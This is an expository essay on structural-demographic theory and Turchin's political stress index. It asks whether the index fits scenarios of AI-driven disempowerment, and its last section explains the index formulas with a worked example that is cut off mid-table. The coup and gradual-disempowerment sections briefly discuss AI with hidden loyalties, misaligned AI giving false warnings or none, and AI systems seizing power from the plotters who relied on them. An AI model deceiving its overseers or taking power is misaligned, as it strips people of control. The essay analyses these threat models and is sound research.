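# Can Quantitative Models of Societal Collapse Inform Scenarios of AI-Driven Disempowerment?

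## What the models explain and why they are applied to AI

Structural-demographic theory tries to explain why revolutions, civil wars and similar political crises happen when they do. According to the theory, pressures build over decades in the general population, among the elites and in the state, until a chance event sets off a crisis. The American sociologist Jack Goldstone developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s to explain upheavals in early modern Europe and Asia. Peter Turchin, an ecologist who turned to history, and the Russian scholars Sergey Nefedov and Andrey Korotayev later built mathematical versions. Turchin used his to forecast unrest in the United States, and since 2023 he and others have used the theory to consider how artificial intelligence might affect politics.

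### From population growth to revolution

In *Demographic Structural Theory*, Goldstone (2017) recalls being puzzled that governments with armies, large bureaucracies and a great deal of money had lost control of their countries. Everyone seemed to fight at once: elites against the state and each other, peasants against landlords, and workers against employers. Revolutions also came in waves, one stretching from England to China in the mid-seventeenth century and another in the decades around 1800. A foolish king or a costly war might explain one revolution but hardly a wave of them, so Goldstone looked for a cause that could affect all these groups in many countries at the same time.

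He came across it by accident in 1978, when the only teaching work he could find was in a course on the demography of the American family. Historians were just starting to publish good population figures for earlier centuries, and he looked for a pattern in them. He found that population had grown substantially for about half a century before every major revolution or rebellion between 1500 and 1900. It had hardly grown during the calmer periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760.

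Population growth contributed to rebellion through its effects on commoners, elites and the state. With more people on much the same farmland, rents and food prices rose, wages fell, and job-seekers moved to the towns, where agitators could organise them more easily. Landowners and employers profited, so more families could aim for high office. Meanwhile, the state had to pay larger armies as prices rose. It could not create posts as fast as candidates appeared, and both elites and commoners resisted its attempts to raise taxes.

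Goldstone first applied this argument to England, where the Crown's traditional revenues had fallen badly behind inflation before the revolution of 1640. He combined numerical proxies for popular grievance, elite competition and royal debt into one indicator. The indicator stayed low until the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, and then declined. His 1991 book *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* extended the argument to France, the Ottoman Empire and China. The book won a prize from sociologists, but most historians rejected it.

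Turchin and Nefedov added feedback from civil war to population. Civil war lowers birth rates, raises death rates and drives peasants off exposed fields, so a crisis eventually relieves the population pressure that helped cause it, and the process can start again. Korotayev and his colleagues looked at modern Africa and West Asia, where the populations of countries that escape chronic food shortage tend to grow very fast. About twenty years later, these countries tend to have an unusually large number of people in their twenties looking for work.

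The theory needed a further change for rich industrial countries, where population growth no longer threatens people with hunger. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History* (Turchin, 2013) therefore replaces the shortage of land with an oversupply of labour. When more people want work than employers want to hire, the surplus pushes pay down, whether it comes from a high birth rate, immigration, the movement of jobs abroad or a new technology. Turchin measures this with the relative wage, which is a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. It falls whenever GDP per person grows faster than the typical wage, even if that wage buys a little more each year. *Structural-Demographic Theory*, a shorter statement by Turchin, avoids the more familiar labour share of income because it counts the salaries of chief executives and corporate lawyers as wages, and he wants to know what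 goes to everyone else.

### Elites and the posts they compete for

In *End Times* (2023), Turchin defines elites as people with power over others, whatever their talent or merit, and names four sources of that power: force, wealth, office and persuasion. A general, a billionaire, a senior civil servant and a popular broadcaster all qualify. Elite aspirants are people who want such positions but do not yet have them.

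His example is a game of musical chairs in which players are added instead of chairs being removed. The ten chairs stand for positions of power. With eleven players, one is left without a chair. With twenty players, ten are, and with thirty, twenty are. The number of players has not quite tripled, but there are twenty times as many losers. Elite overproduction is the same problem in a society, where more people hold or seek elite positions than there are positions. Many of the losers settle for something else. Those who turn against the existing order after failing to get a position are the counter-elites.

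Turchin gives counter-elites a large role because he thinks popular anger achieves little without organisers. Poor workers may riot over pay, but educated people with money and connections can build a party or an army. He cites early Rome, where the patricians stopped admitting newcomers and then faced a long struggle with rich and prominent plebeians. Surplus elites also weaken the state from inside, because impoverished gentlemen press it for salaries it cannot afford.

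The Black Death of 1347–52 killed so many people in Western Europe that labour became scarce. If population pressure alone caused instability, peace should have followed fairly soon. Instead, France had about a century of turmoil, which Turchin attributes to a surplus of nobles that took generations of civil war and loss of rank to shrink. He offers this explanation after the fact, and a historian of the Hundred Years' War could offer others, but it distinguishes his theory from plain Malthusianism, in which population pressure on the food supply drives everything else.

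*There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, an essay on the political scientist Yascha Mounk's site, disputes that the condition exists today and calls Turchin's thesis "conceptually confused and empirically false".

The third part is the state, specifically whether it can cover its expenses and whether people trust it. A government that cannot pay its soldiers, or that its own officials no longer believe in, may fall to a challenge that a solvent, trusted one would survive. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) formalizes the model by multiplying a measure of each of the three parts to get the political stress index, Ψ.

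### Pressures, triggers and cycles

Goldstone compared revolutions to earthquakes, in which strain builds up along a fault for a long time until a small slip releases it. Turchin (2011), in *Social Tipping Points and Trend Reversals*, gives the example of the Tunisian fruit vendor who set himself on fire, an act that began the Arab uprisings of 2010–11. Nobody could have predicted that act, but an analyst might have noticed the strain beforehand: large numbers of unemployed young graduates, fast-growing cities, and governments spending heavily on subsidies. A government might therefore use the theory to foresee a dangerous decade, but not to predict the month in which unrest will begin or the grievance that will set it off.

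It also makes the theory harder to refute. If pressure is high and no unrest follows, a defender can always reply that there was no trigger. Turchin and Korotayev partly address this problem in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (2020). They argue that pent-up pressure itself produces many of the triggers, so a long period of high pressure without unrest should count against the theory.

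Pressure builds and is released in what Turchin calls secular cycles, meaning cycles that last for centuries. A typical agrarian state had a century or more of internal peace and then about as long of recurrent internal war, so a full cycle took two to three hundred years. In his chronology, France was orderly from 1450 to 1560 and then torn by religious wars and revolts until 1660. A second calm lasted until 1780, followed by revolutions until 1870. These cycles are tendencies with no fixed length. A milder climate, better technology or a successful conquest can delay the crisis. Emigration seems to have delayed it in nineteenth-century Britain, and Goldstone now concedes that he gave too little weight to the settlers, both workers and ambitious younger sons, who left for the colonies and the United States.

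A shorter cycle sometimes appears on top of the long one. Turchin (2012) found peaks of American political violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, about fifty years apart. He calls this the fathers-and-sons cycle and explains that people who have lived through violence are anxious to avoid more of it, while their grandchildren have no such memory. The evidence for this cycle is weaker than for the long one, because the Chinese records show no fifty-year cycle and the American peak expected around 1820 is missing. Turchin and Korotayev place it outside structural-demographic theory. The next peak was due around 2020, when Turchin also expected the slow pressures to be high, so the American unrest of those years is not enough to determine which of the two contributed to it.

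### Unrest, breakdown, collapse and disempowerment

Turchin's work is mostly about unrest, which is milder than the societal collapse that reviewers have said it predicts. *Unrest* means demonstrations, riots and political violence, which researchers can count. The data that Turchin and Korotayev use, for instance, define a riot as a violent clash involving more than a hundred citizens. In these data, riots and peaceful anti-government demonstrations in the United States both rose about tenfold after 2010, with demonstrations five times as frequent as riots, but the federal government continued to govern throughout.

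*State breakdown* is the loss of central control through revolution, civil war or the collapse of government, as in England in the 1640s or France after 1789. Goldstone distinguished it from unrest when he wrote about his own country, the United States. In 1991 he expected polarised elites, growing debt and decaying public services there, but said explicitly that he did not expect the state to break down.

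The *collapse of a society* goes further than a change of regime, because it includes the failure of institutions and ways of life that normally survive such a change. French society, for example, survived several revolutions. Hoyer et al. (2025) treat complete collapse as the extreme end of crisis, and they also study societies that reformed in time to avoid the worst, including early republican Rome and mid-nineteenth-century England. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, pictures a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley that opens out at the bottom. Societies approach a crisis by much the same route but leave it by many, from reform without bloodshed to ruin. If he is right, even an index that tracks the approach perfectly gives little information about the outcome.

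*Disempowerment*, by contrast, is a lasting loss of most people's influence over the economy and the state, whether to AI systems or to the few people who control them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this could happen without a coup or a machine revolt. They argue that economies and states have served human interests because they could not run without human participation. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, they say, firms and governments have less incentive to keep people content. Each loss of influence also makes the next one harder to resist, since companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing law and public opinion.

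Disempowerment can also happen without a riot. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could pay down its debt and hand out generous benefits. This would tend to lower the pressures measured in the theory, even as citizens lost any means of insisting on such policies. Conversely, a country can be full of protest because its people still expect protest to work. So a model that forecasts unrest well could be uninformative, or even misleading, about disempowerment.

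### Why AI looks like a case for the theory

People still apply the theory to AI because several things that AI may do resemble the conditions it associates with crisis. In *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* (November 2023), Turchin argues that AI threatens people with advanced degrees, who have far more means of organising than the people without degrees whom earlier machines mainly displaced. He worries most about lawyers because many revolutionary leaders trained in law, including Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. America had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Their starting salaries had already split into a well-paid group near $190,000 and a larger one near $60,000, often with heavy student debt, and he cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that software could automate 44 per cent of legal work. He expects large numbers of able young people to have no prospects and strong reasons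 to become counter-elites. A 2025 article in Small Wars Journal draws on both Turchin and Goldstone to give a similar warning about the loss of elite jobs.

Others worry about wages and ownership. *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job* (Gioino, 2026) reports the economist's fear that AI will enrich a small class of technology owners and worsen both economic and political inequality. The Oxford economist Carvalho thinks that without countermeasures, such as a stronger competition policy, the resulting inequality would be far greater than any so far. The theory treats low relative wages, graduates with blocked careers and growing wealth at the top as signs of danger.

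The evidence so far supports some of these claims better than others. Fortune (2026), summarizing Wall Street research in September, found no general destruction of jobs, but it did find profit margins near their post-war highs and slower wage growth, with the worst slowdown among the lowest-paid workers in the most exposed occupations. It called the idea of a vulnerable elite a myth. On that reading, AI is already pushing down relative wages but has not yet ruined large numbers of lawyers.

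The resemblance is also looser than it first appears. In Turchin's account, cheap labour enriches employers, more people climb into the elite, and candidates come to outnumber posts. AI could produce the same surplus by destroying posts. If eleven candidates were competing for ten posts and AI eliminated five of them, six candidates would miss out instead of one, even though the number of candidates hadn't grown. The frustration may be just as great, but the theory draws mostly on historical cases in which the number of candidates grew, and graduates who lose a career may not behave like those who never had one.

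A deeper difficulty is that, if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could raise the pressures in Turchin's theory while weakening the people who are supposed to exert them. Turchin's essay opens with the number of horses in the United States, which fell from 21 million to 3 million between 1900 and 1960 as engines took over their work. This caused no political disturbance because horses have no social power, and Turchin's point is that graduates do. But part of what makes people dangerous to a government is popular leverage, the influence they have because rulers and owners need their work, taxes, military service or consent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to erode this leverage.

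The resemblance between AI's effects and the theory's inputs is a good enough reason to try the model, but its results need further support. Someone who computes a rising Ψ for the 2030s still has to show that the index matched earlier crises when tested on data that could have proved it wrong, and that the crisis it indicates is the one people fear from AI. They also have to show that angry workers and shut-out graduates could still pressure a government to respond.

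## Choosing the AI scenario and the outcome to predict

Writers on AI use the word "disempowerment" for very different futures. In one, unemployed lawyers lead a revolution. In another, nobody revolts and elections continue, but their results gradually stop mattering. A model of state breakdown might work well for the first future and be useless for the second, so anyone applying it has to choose a scenario and an outcome to predict before collecting data.

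Disempowerment also has to mean more than losing an election or a civil war, because the losing side can regain power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have no realistic way of regaining it. They might still be numerous and well off. By this test, a revolution that ended in dictatorship would count as permanent disempowerment only if nobody could ever undo it. The paper's scale of influence runs from 0 to 1, but a single number cannot show how evenly people share that influence.

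### Displaced graduates

In the scenario closest to structural-demographic theory, from Turchin's 2023 essay, graduates who lose their prospects to AI become counter-elites and lead workers who are already angry about their pay. Turchin writes that many past societies got into this position and that "the usual outcome is a revolution or a civil war, or both". He expects the shock within roughly a decade, so by the early 2030s. The present rulers would lose power to the counter-elites, or at least have to fight them for it.

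Turchin's main example is lawyers, because the United States had a surplus of them before generative AI arrived. The gap between well-paid and struggling law graduates opened during the 1990s. About a quarter of reported starting salaries are in the upper group and about half are in the lower, with almost none in between. Many graduates in the lower group owe $160,000 or more. When a reader complained that the salary chart was old, Turchin replied that in newer data the upper group earns even more but has shrunk. Competition was therefore getting harsher before AI had much effect. For AI's effect, he relies on the Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44 per cent of legal work.

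That estimate is weak evidence because it refers to work rather than jobs. A law firm whose software halves the time needed for a contract could dismiss lawyers, but it could also lower its fees and take on more clients. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) also shows that current models differ widely about which occupations and sectors are vulnerable. The theory could apply to any large group of blocked candidates for elite posts. But Turchin chose lawyers because they have so often led revolutions, and surplus accountants or programmers might be less dangerous to a government.

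Another reader objected that America has no large generation of angry young people and no revolutionary story about a better future. Turchin agreed that the most recent youth bulge peaked in the late 2010s and that the number of Americans in the most volatile age group is now falling, but he does not consider youth bulges the most important cause of instability. The second objection is harder to answer within the theory, and Goldstone himself has since written that he understated the part ideology plays in causing revolutions. An index built from wages, the number of elites and state finances could be high in a country whose discontented people have no common cause.

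Turchin expects people to learn to work with intelligent machines in the long run, so the crisis he describes is a transition after which human work still has value. The other scenarios start from the possibility that human work will have no value.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep institutions working for them. One is voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The other is supplying the labour and thought that institutions need to function. The second is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen an economy without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

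Competition drives the change. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Firms and students stop investing in skills they expect AI to overtake, which makes people easier to replace. Wages may rise for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. Something similar happens in culture and government. Until now, an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology. A government whose police and army rely on AI has fewer human officers who might refuse an order.

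Kulveit and colleagues think that trying to repair the economy by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to politics. Citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their taxes, so leverage would shift from citizens to the state.

In this scenario, most people, and eventually perhaps everyone, lose power to AI systems and the institutions that run on them. In the milder form, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while making a shrinking share of the decisions. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford land, energy and other necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political version of this scenario, in which elections still take place but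 representatives ratify whatever algorithms recommend.

A researcher who counted riots and coups in such a country would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues propose other measures, including AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. They would also track labour's share of GDP, the only one of these measures that resembles anything in the political stress index, Ψ. In that index, low pay is a cause of the crisis, not the crisis itself.

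The most important objection to a breakdown model is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse and treating the public as onlookers. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The workers now under threat are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička pictures a society split between people who make their living from the AI industry and people who have lost theirs to it. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause an upheaval before the technology arrives.

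If he is right, gradual disempowerment might pass through something like Turchin's scenario, and Ψ would be useful for that stage. But his historical cases support only half of this argument, that displaced workers revolt. He acknowledges that the direct impact of those revolts was often short-lived and that present protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it has any effect. They give reasons for thinking this is possible, but little evidence about how well it would work against a determined population.

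Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has a different doubt. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he accepts that most people could lose power this way but does not see how everyone could. If wages vanish, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the American and Chinese governments would have AI advisers to warn them, and are few enough to agree on a response.

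Davidson makes an exception for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its users do not want, because it might give false warnings or none at all. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Defenders of the gradual account have answered that rulers can keep formal power after losing control over decisions. Much of British government still happens in the King's name, though he decides almost none of it. This example supports them less than they suppose, because English kings did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. If AI systems gained power as Parliament did, there would be plenty of violence for a breakdown model to detect.

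Their argument about property is better. Someone who earns a wage can survive losing their savings, but someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments may not survive losing those, so a theft or a change in the law would do far more harm than it does today. This is a good reason to doubt that ownership will protect ordinary people, but a weaker reason to think that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose power too.

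Researchers have so far formalized only parts of the scenario. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill, assuming that people learn by practising and by building on what they already know, and that they forget what they do not use. In the model, people are stably independent until AI capability passes a threshold of about 0.85 on its scale. They then become dependent on AI, and recovery is extremely slow. Requiring them to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserves most of their ability. The model does not include a government, so it cannot show what happens to people's political influence.

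*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, adds a possible earlier stage. Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI. If the teams that succeed are those whose human members leave much of their judgement to the AI, the work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

### The intelligence curse

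In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) mostly assume that humans stay in charge, and ask what those humans would still want from everyone else. They expect companies to automate from the bottom up, first by no longer hiring junior employees, then by dismissing the ones they have, and then by replacing managers. In their example, an AI system in 2030 does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, and a firm that keeps the employee loses to competitors that use the AI.

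The replacement may be less orderly than this. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how firms combine people and machines, firms can reduce their human share step by step, or human employment can collapse suddenly. The collapse can occur when some firms use only machines and others only people, because a further improvement in AI can then eliminate the all-human firms at once. An index calculated from slow-moving annual figures would give little warning of such a collapse.

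According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Income from AI removes the first reason. A government that lives on AI income earns no return from good schools. The same incentive leads some oil states to neglect their citizens, though Drago and Laine acknowledge that others are generous. Ordinary people lose power to whoever owns or controls the AI. The outcome to measure is how much governments and companies still invest in people who no longer bring them income, for instance through education, health care and pay.

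The second reason still holds, at least for a time, because a government has to satisfy citizens who can remove it. The size of the curse therefore depends on popular leverage as well as on where the money comes from. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes what might happen if that leverage disappeared too, which he treats as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He argues that rich countries built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution, and that once neither production nor military power depends on the population, elites will have an incentive to undo those reforms and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. He also imagines AI companies cutting off a country's access to their systems, which would work like a national strike by the owners of the machines.

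Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, turn part of this argument into a formal model. Workers decide whether to join a revolt, which succeeds if enough of them take part, but each has only a rough idea of how many that is. Those who stay at home keep their wages. Those who join a successful revolt get a reward that grows with the income of capital, and the capitalists lose their capital for good. If the government does nothing to prevent a revolt, the chance that it survives is

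P = L / (β × C)

where L is labour's share of national income, C is capital's share, and β measures how strongly capital's income tempts workers to revolt. Suppose automation reduces labour's share from 60 to 50 per cent. L divided by C falls from 1.5 to 1, so the government's chance of survival falls by a third, whatever the value of β. So far this is close to Turchin's reasoning about the relative wage.

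The model then adds a government controlled by the capitalists, which can buy workers off or repress them. Buying them off becomes more expensive as automation spreads, because the government must replace more lost wages, while repression costs a fixed proportion of output. As capital accumulates, the government therefore tends to choose repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak enough for cheap redistribution to contain it. Automation then continues until no work is left for people. The result holds even when firms can invent new tasks for workers.

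This complicates the use of Ψ here, because under repression the risk of revolt in the model no longer depends on labour's share. Relative wages could fall almost to zero and raise Turchin's measure of popular anger even though revolt had become unlikely. Governments have responded in both ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the Mexican state repressed miners who feared displacement, whereas American authorities compensated coal miners after the strikes of 1902 and 1943.

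The model also leaves out any effect of automation on how many rebels it takes to succeed. If AI also made crowds easier to control or strikes pointless, workers would be weaker than the formula implies. Acemoglu and colleagues do mention that AI surveillance could make repression cheaper, which would strengthen their conclusion.

The obvious remedy is to settle how AI income is distributed while citizens still have influence. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a tax on the use of AI and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax might protect people's incomes, but they would still depend on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues worry. A later government could stop the payments, and citizens would need another way to make it reconsider.

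### Seizure of power by a small group

The last scenario is a coup aided by AI, which requires neither mass unemployment nor a long decline. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and cyber attack. They think leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that one could happen even in an established democracy.

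*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact, stated in its summary, that even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could take over their work and be loyal only to the person at the top. It could also have hidden loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves. Everyone else, including most of the existing elite, would lose power to this small group. The outcome to predict is whether someone seizes control illegitimately and whether anyone can reverse it.

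A successful coup could leave central control stronger than before, so it may differ from the state breakdown that Ψ concerns. Public debt and quarrelling elites might make a coup easier. But a solvent and peaceful country with a low Ψ could be just as vulnerable if one organisation controlled AI that nobody else could match.

Acemoglu and colleagues provide a looser link to economic conditions. In an extension of their model, workers in a democracy vote for the highest tax that the government can collect. As capital accumulates, its owners increasingly prefer to overthrow the democracy and rule by repression. With a very large stock of capital, they do so if the highest feasible tax rate exceeds

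1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where χ is the chance that repression fails and R is its cost as a proportion of output. In one of their illustrations, χ is 5 per cent and R is 65 per cent, which puts the limit at about 67 per cent. If AI reduced the cost of repression to 30 per cent of output, the limit would fall to about 34 per cent, and a democracy with fairly ordinary taxes could be at risk. These are not forecasts, and the model treats all owners of capital as a single group, whereas Forethought's scenario needs only a handful of people. But they do show how cheaper repression could threaten a democracy without any increase in popular anger.

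One objection is that the plotters might not keep the power they seized. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who relies on AI to take over a country must trust it and cannot easily use other people to control it. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people's cooperation, but a government could build restrictions into its military systems that are harder to ignore than the customs that restrain human officers. Davidson still worries more about a coup than about the slower loss of power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a coup would leave power in fewer hands.

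### Matching the index to the outcome

Goldstone devised the original index to explain state breakdown, and Turchin adapted it to forecast political violence as well. Ψ is therefore meant to predict revolution and civil war, the outcomes in Turchin's AI scenario. In the other scenarios, it might detect an intermediate development, such as falling relative wages or a revolt that interrupts the process. A fall in Ψ would be harder to interpret, since it could result from either a more responsive government or a large income from AI.

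| Scenario | Who loses power to whom | Outcome to measure | Time scale | Does Ψ measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced graduates | Present rulers, to counter-elites | Revolution or civil war | About a decade from 2023 | Directly: it estimates the pressure towards this outcome |
| Gradual disempowerment | Most or all people, to AI systems and the institutions that run on them | Human share of income and of important decisions, and whether people can regain influence | Probably decades, with no agreed date | Indirectly: it may register falling pay or resistance, but not lost influence |
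| Intelligence curse | Ordinary people, to the owners and controllers of AI | Investment in people who no longer bring in income | Years to decades after AI can replace most workers | Indirectly: it includes relative wages, but repression or handouts could prevent revolt |
| Seizure of power | Nearly everyone, to a small group | An illegitimate takeover that others cannot reverse | Sudden, once AI can replace the people a coup needs | Indirectly: it may show an opening for plotters, but not their access to AI |

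## Computing the political stress index

Anyone with a spreadsheet and eight annual figures can compute the political stress index. Turchin combines the figures into one component for the general population, one for the elites and one for the state, and then multiplies them:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) represents how ready ordinary people are to join a protest or revolt. Elite mobilization potential (EMP) represents competition within the elite, and state fiscal distress (SFD) represents the weakness of the government. Their product, Ψ, has no natural unit, so a value of 0.00007 means nothing by itself, but a rise to 0.00014 over thirty years means the pressure has doubled. Researchers can therefore use Ψ to follow one country over time, but not to rank countries.

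### The general population

MMP = (1 / w) × urban share × youth share

Here w is the relative wage, a typical worker's wage divided by GDP per person. Because MMP is divided by w, it doubles if w halves. The urban share is the proportion of people living in cities, where protests are easier to organise. The youth share is the proportion aged 20 to 29. Turchin includes it because a large generation of young adults has more trouble finding work, and because people of that age are especially open to radical ideas.

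For the United States, he takes wages and GDP from MeasuringWorth (a database of historical economic statistics), the urban share from the *Historical Statistics of the United States*, and ages from the Census Bureau. Urbanization mattered a great deal in the nineteenth century, when Americans were moving to the cities, but in a country that is already 80 per cent urban, further urbanization can raise MMP by at most a quarter.

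Goldstone's original index also combined wages, urbanization and the youth bulge, but it used real wages, meaning what a wage can buy. Turchin kept the general logic, changed the formulas and replaced real wages with relative ones. For example, if real wages rise by 10 per cent while GDP per person rises by 37.5 per cent, the relative wage falls by 20 per cent and MMP rises by 25 per cent, even though workers can buy more. Goldstone credits much of the model's success in America to this change, because American real wages have mostly risen since 1800, in turbulent periods as well as calm ones.

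### The elites

EMP = (1 / ε) × (e / s)

In this formula, e is the elite's share of the population, ε (epsilon) is average elite income divided by GDP per person, and s is the number of government posts per person. The factor 1/ε represents competition for money, which rises as average elite income falls relative to GDP per person. The factor e/s is the number of elite members per government post and represents competition for office.

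Late imperial China shows how e/s can rise even if the elite's share of the population does not. *Structural-Demographic Analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) Collapse in China* (Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a population that multiplied while the number of elite positions stagnated. If a population quadruples while the elite's share and the number of posts stay the same, s falls to a quarter and e/s quadruples. In the United States before the Civil War, s rose as federal employment grew from about 0.5 to more than 1 per thousand people, which by itself would have halved e/s.

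For the modern United States, Turchin treats s as constant and drops it, since a constant does not affect relative change. Someone studying AI might want to restore it, because replacing civil servants with software would lower s and raise EMP. But s covers only government posts, so it would not reflect the loss of law firm partnerships, the kind of career that Turchin expects AI to destroy.

### The state

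SFD = (debt / GDP) × distrust

The debt figures come from the US Treasury. Distrust is the proportion of Americans who tell the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only "some of the time" or "never". Turchin's modern American index starts in 1958 because this polling series began then. He multiplies debt by distrust because a trusted government can carry a large debt cheaply, while a distrusted one may suddenly be unable to borrow.

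A more direct measure would be the share of government revenue that is spent on servicing the debt. If this share exceeds 1, the government cannot pay its creditors out of its income. Turchin considers this measure in his 2013 book manuscript but chooses opinion polls instead, because investors can lose confidence too suddenly for anyone to forecast it.

These early texts contain two slips in their formulas. The manuscript multiplies debt by trust instead of distrust, and the 2013 article at one point divides debt by population instead of GDP. Turchin and Korotayev give the correct version, in which distrust is 1 minus the proportion of people who trust the government.

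### Calculating the size and income of the elite

Most of these inputs are available from official statistics, but e and ε are not. Turchin therefore calculates both from the relative wage.

He assumes that the number of elites, E, grows through births and through people moving up from the general population, N:

dE/dt = rE + μN

where r is the rate of population growth and μ is net upward mobility. If elites and commoners grow at the same rate r, births do not change the elite's share of the population, and de/dt is simply μ. Turchin then assumes that low relative wages leave more money for employers and so help more people climb into the elite:

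de/dt = μ0 × (w0 − w) / w

The parameter w0 is the relative wage at which as many people leave the elite as enter it. The elite grows when w is below w0 and shrinks when w is above it. The parameter μ0 sets how fast this happens, and its value depends on how the user measures e. If the user rescales e from a true proportion, such as 0.02, so that it starts at 1, μ0 has to be fifty times as large to describe the same growth. Turchin uses 0.002 in one model and 0.1 in another, and other researchers have disputed these values.

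For elite income, he assumes that elites divide among themselves everything that workers do not receive. Let G be GDP, W the wage and L the number of workers. Each member of the elite then gets (G − WL)/E on average. Dividing by GDP per person, G/N, gives

ε = (1 − λw) / e

where λ is L/N, the proportion of the whole population that has a job. It is usually about 0.5, because children and most old people do not work. The product λw is the workers' share of GDP, and 1 − λw is the share left for the elite.

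This is a crude assumption. With w = 1, λ = 0.5 and e = 0.02, ε is 25. If GDP per person were $80,000, the average member of the elite would receive $2 million a year. But part of that money pays for pensions, public services and new machinery. Turchin thought the assumption reasonable for the nineteenth century, when the American government spent only a few per cent of GDP. He wrote that the twentieth century needed a version that separated the state from private business. Turchin and Korotayev nevertheless give the simple formula in their account of the modern American model.

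Putting the formula for ε into the one for EMP gives

EMP = e² / (s × (1 − λw))

So if s is constant, EMP is proportional to e²/(1 − λw), and doubling the elite's share quadruples it. Stachowiak and Pasek (2025) point out in *Political Stress Index of Poland* that this counts e twice, which makes EMP dominate the whole index. The square has some justification, since an extra member of the elite may compete for both money and office. But it comes from multiplying the terms for the two kinds of competition, and Turchin did not estimate from data how strongly unrest responds to elite numbers.

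Stachowiak and Pasek also found that nothing in the equation for de/dt keeps e between 0 and 1. For example, if μ0 = 0.1, w0 = 1 and the elite starts at 2 per cent of the population, the elite grows to include everyone in under forty years when w stays at 0.8, and its share becomes negative in little more than a year when w stays at 1.2.

Low wages add more to the elite than equally high wages remove. If w0 is 1, (w0 − w)/w is 0.25 at a wage of 0.8 but only −0.17 at a wage of 1.2. The elite would therefore grow even if wages spent equal time above and below w0. Stachowiak and Pasek calculate that when the wage swings smoothly between b − a and b + a, e returns to its starting point only if w0 equals √(b² − a²), which is about 0.98 for swings between 0.8 and 1.2. Even a small error in w0 can thus make a stable elite grow without limit in the model.

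They fix the first problem by multiplying the right-hand side by e(1 − e), which slows the change as e approaches 0 or 1. When e is 0.02, this factor is also about 0.02, so a μ0 of 0.1 gives nearly the same initial growth as 0.002 gives without the factor. They call this fix ad hoc. It prevents impossible results but does not show that wages determine the size of the elite.

### A worked example

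Consider a rich country with a relative wage of 1, in which half the population works and 2 per cent belong to the elite. Eighty per cent of the people live in cities and 14 per cent are in their twenties. Public debt equals GDP, and 80 per cent of the population distrusts the government. With s constant and left out, the calculation runs as follows:

MMP = (1/1) × 0.8 × 0.14 = 0.112

ε = (1 − 0.5 × 1) / 0.02 = 25

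EMP = 0.02 / 25 = 0.0008

SFD = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

Ψ = 0.112 × 0.0008 × 0.8 = 0.0000717

Now let the relative wage fall to 0.8 while everything else stays the same, and then let the elite grow from 2 to 3 per cent of the population.

| | w | e | ε | MMP | EMP | SFD | Ψ (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 0.02 | 25 | 0.112 | 0.00080 | 0.8 | 1.00 |
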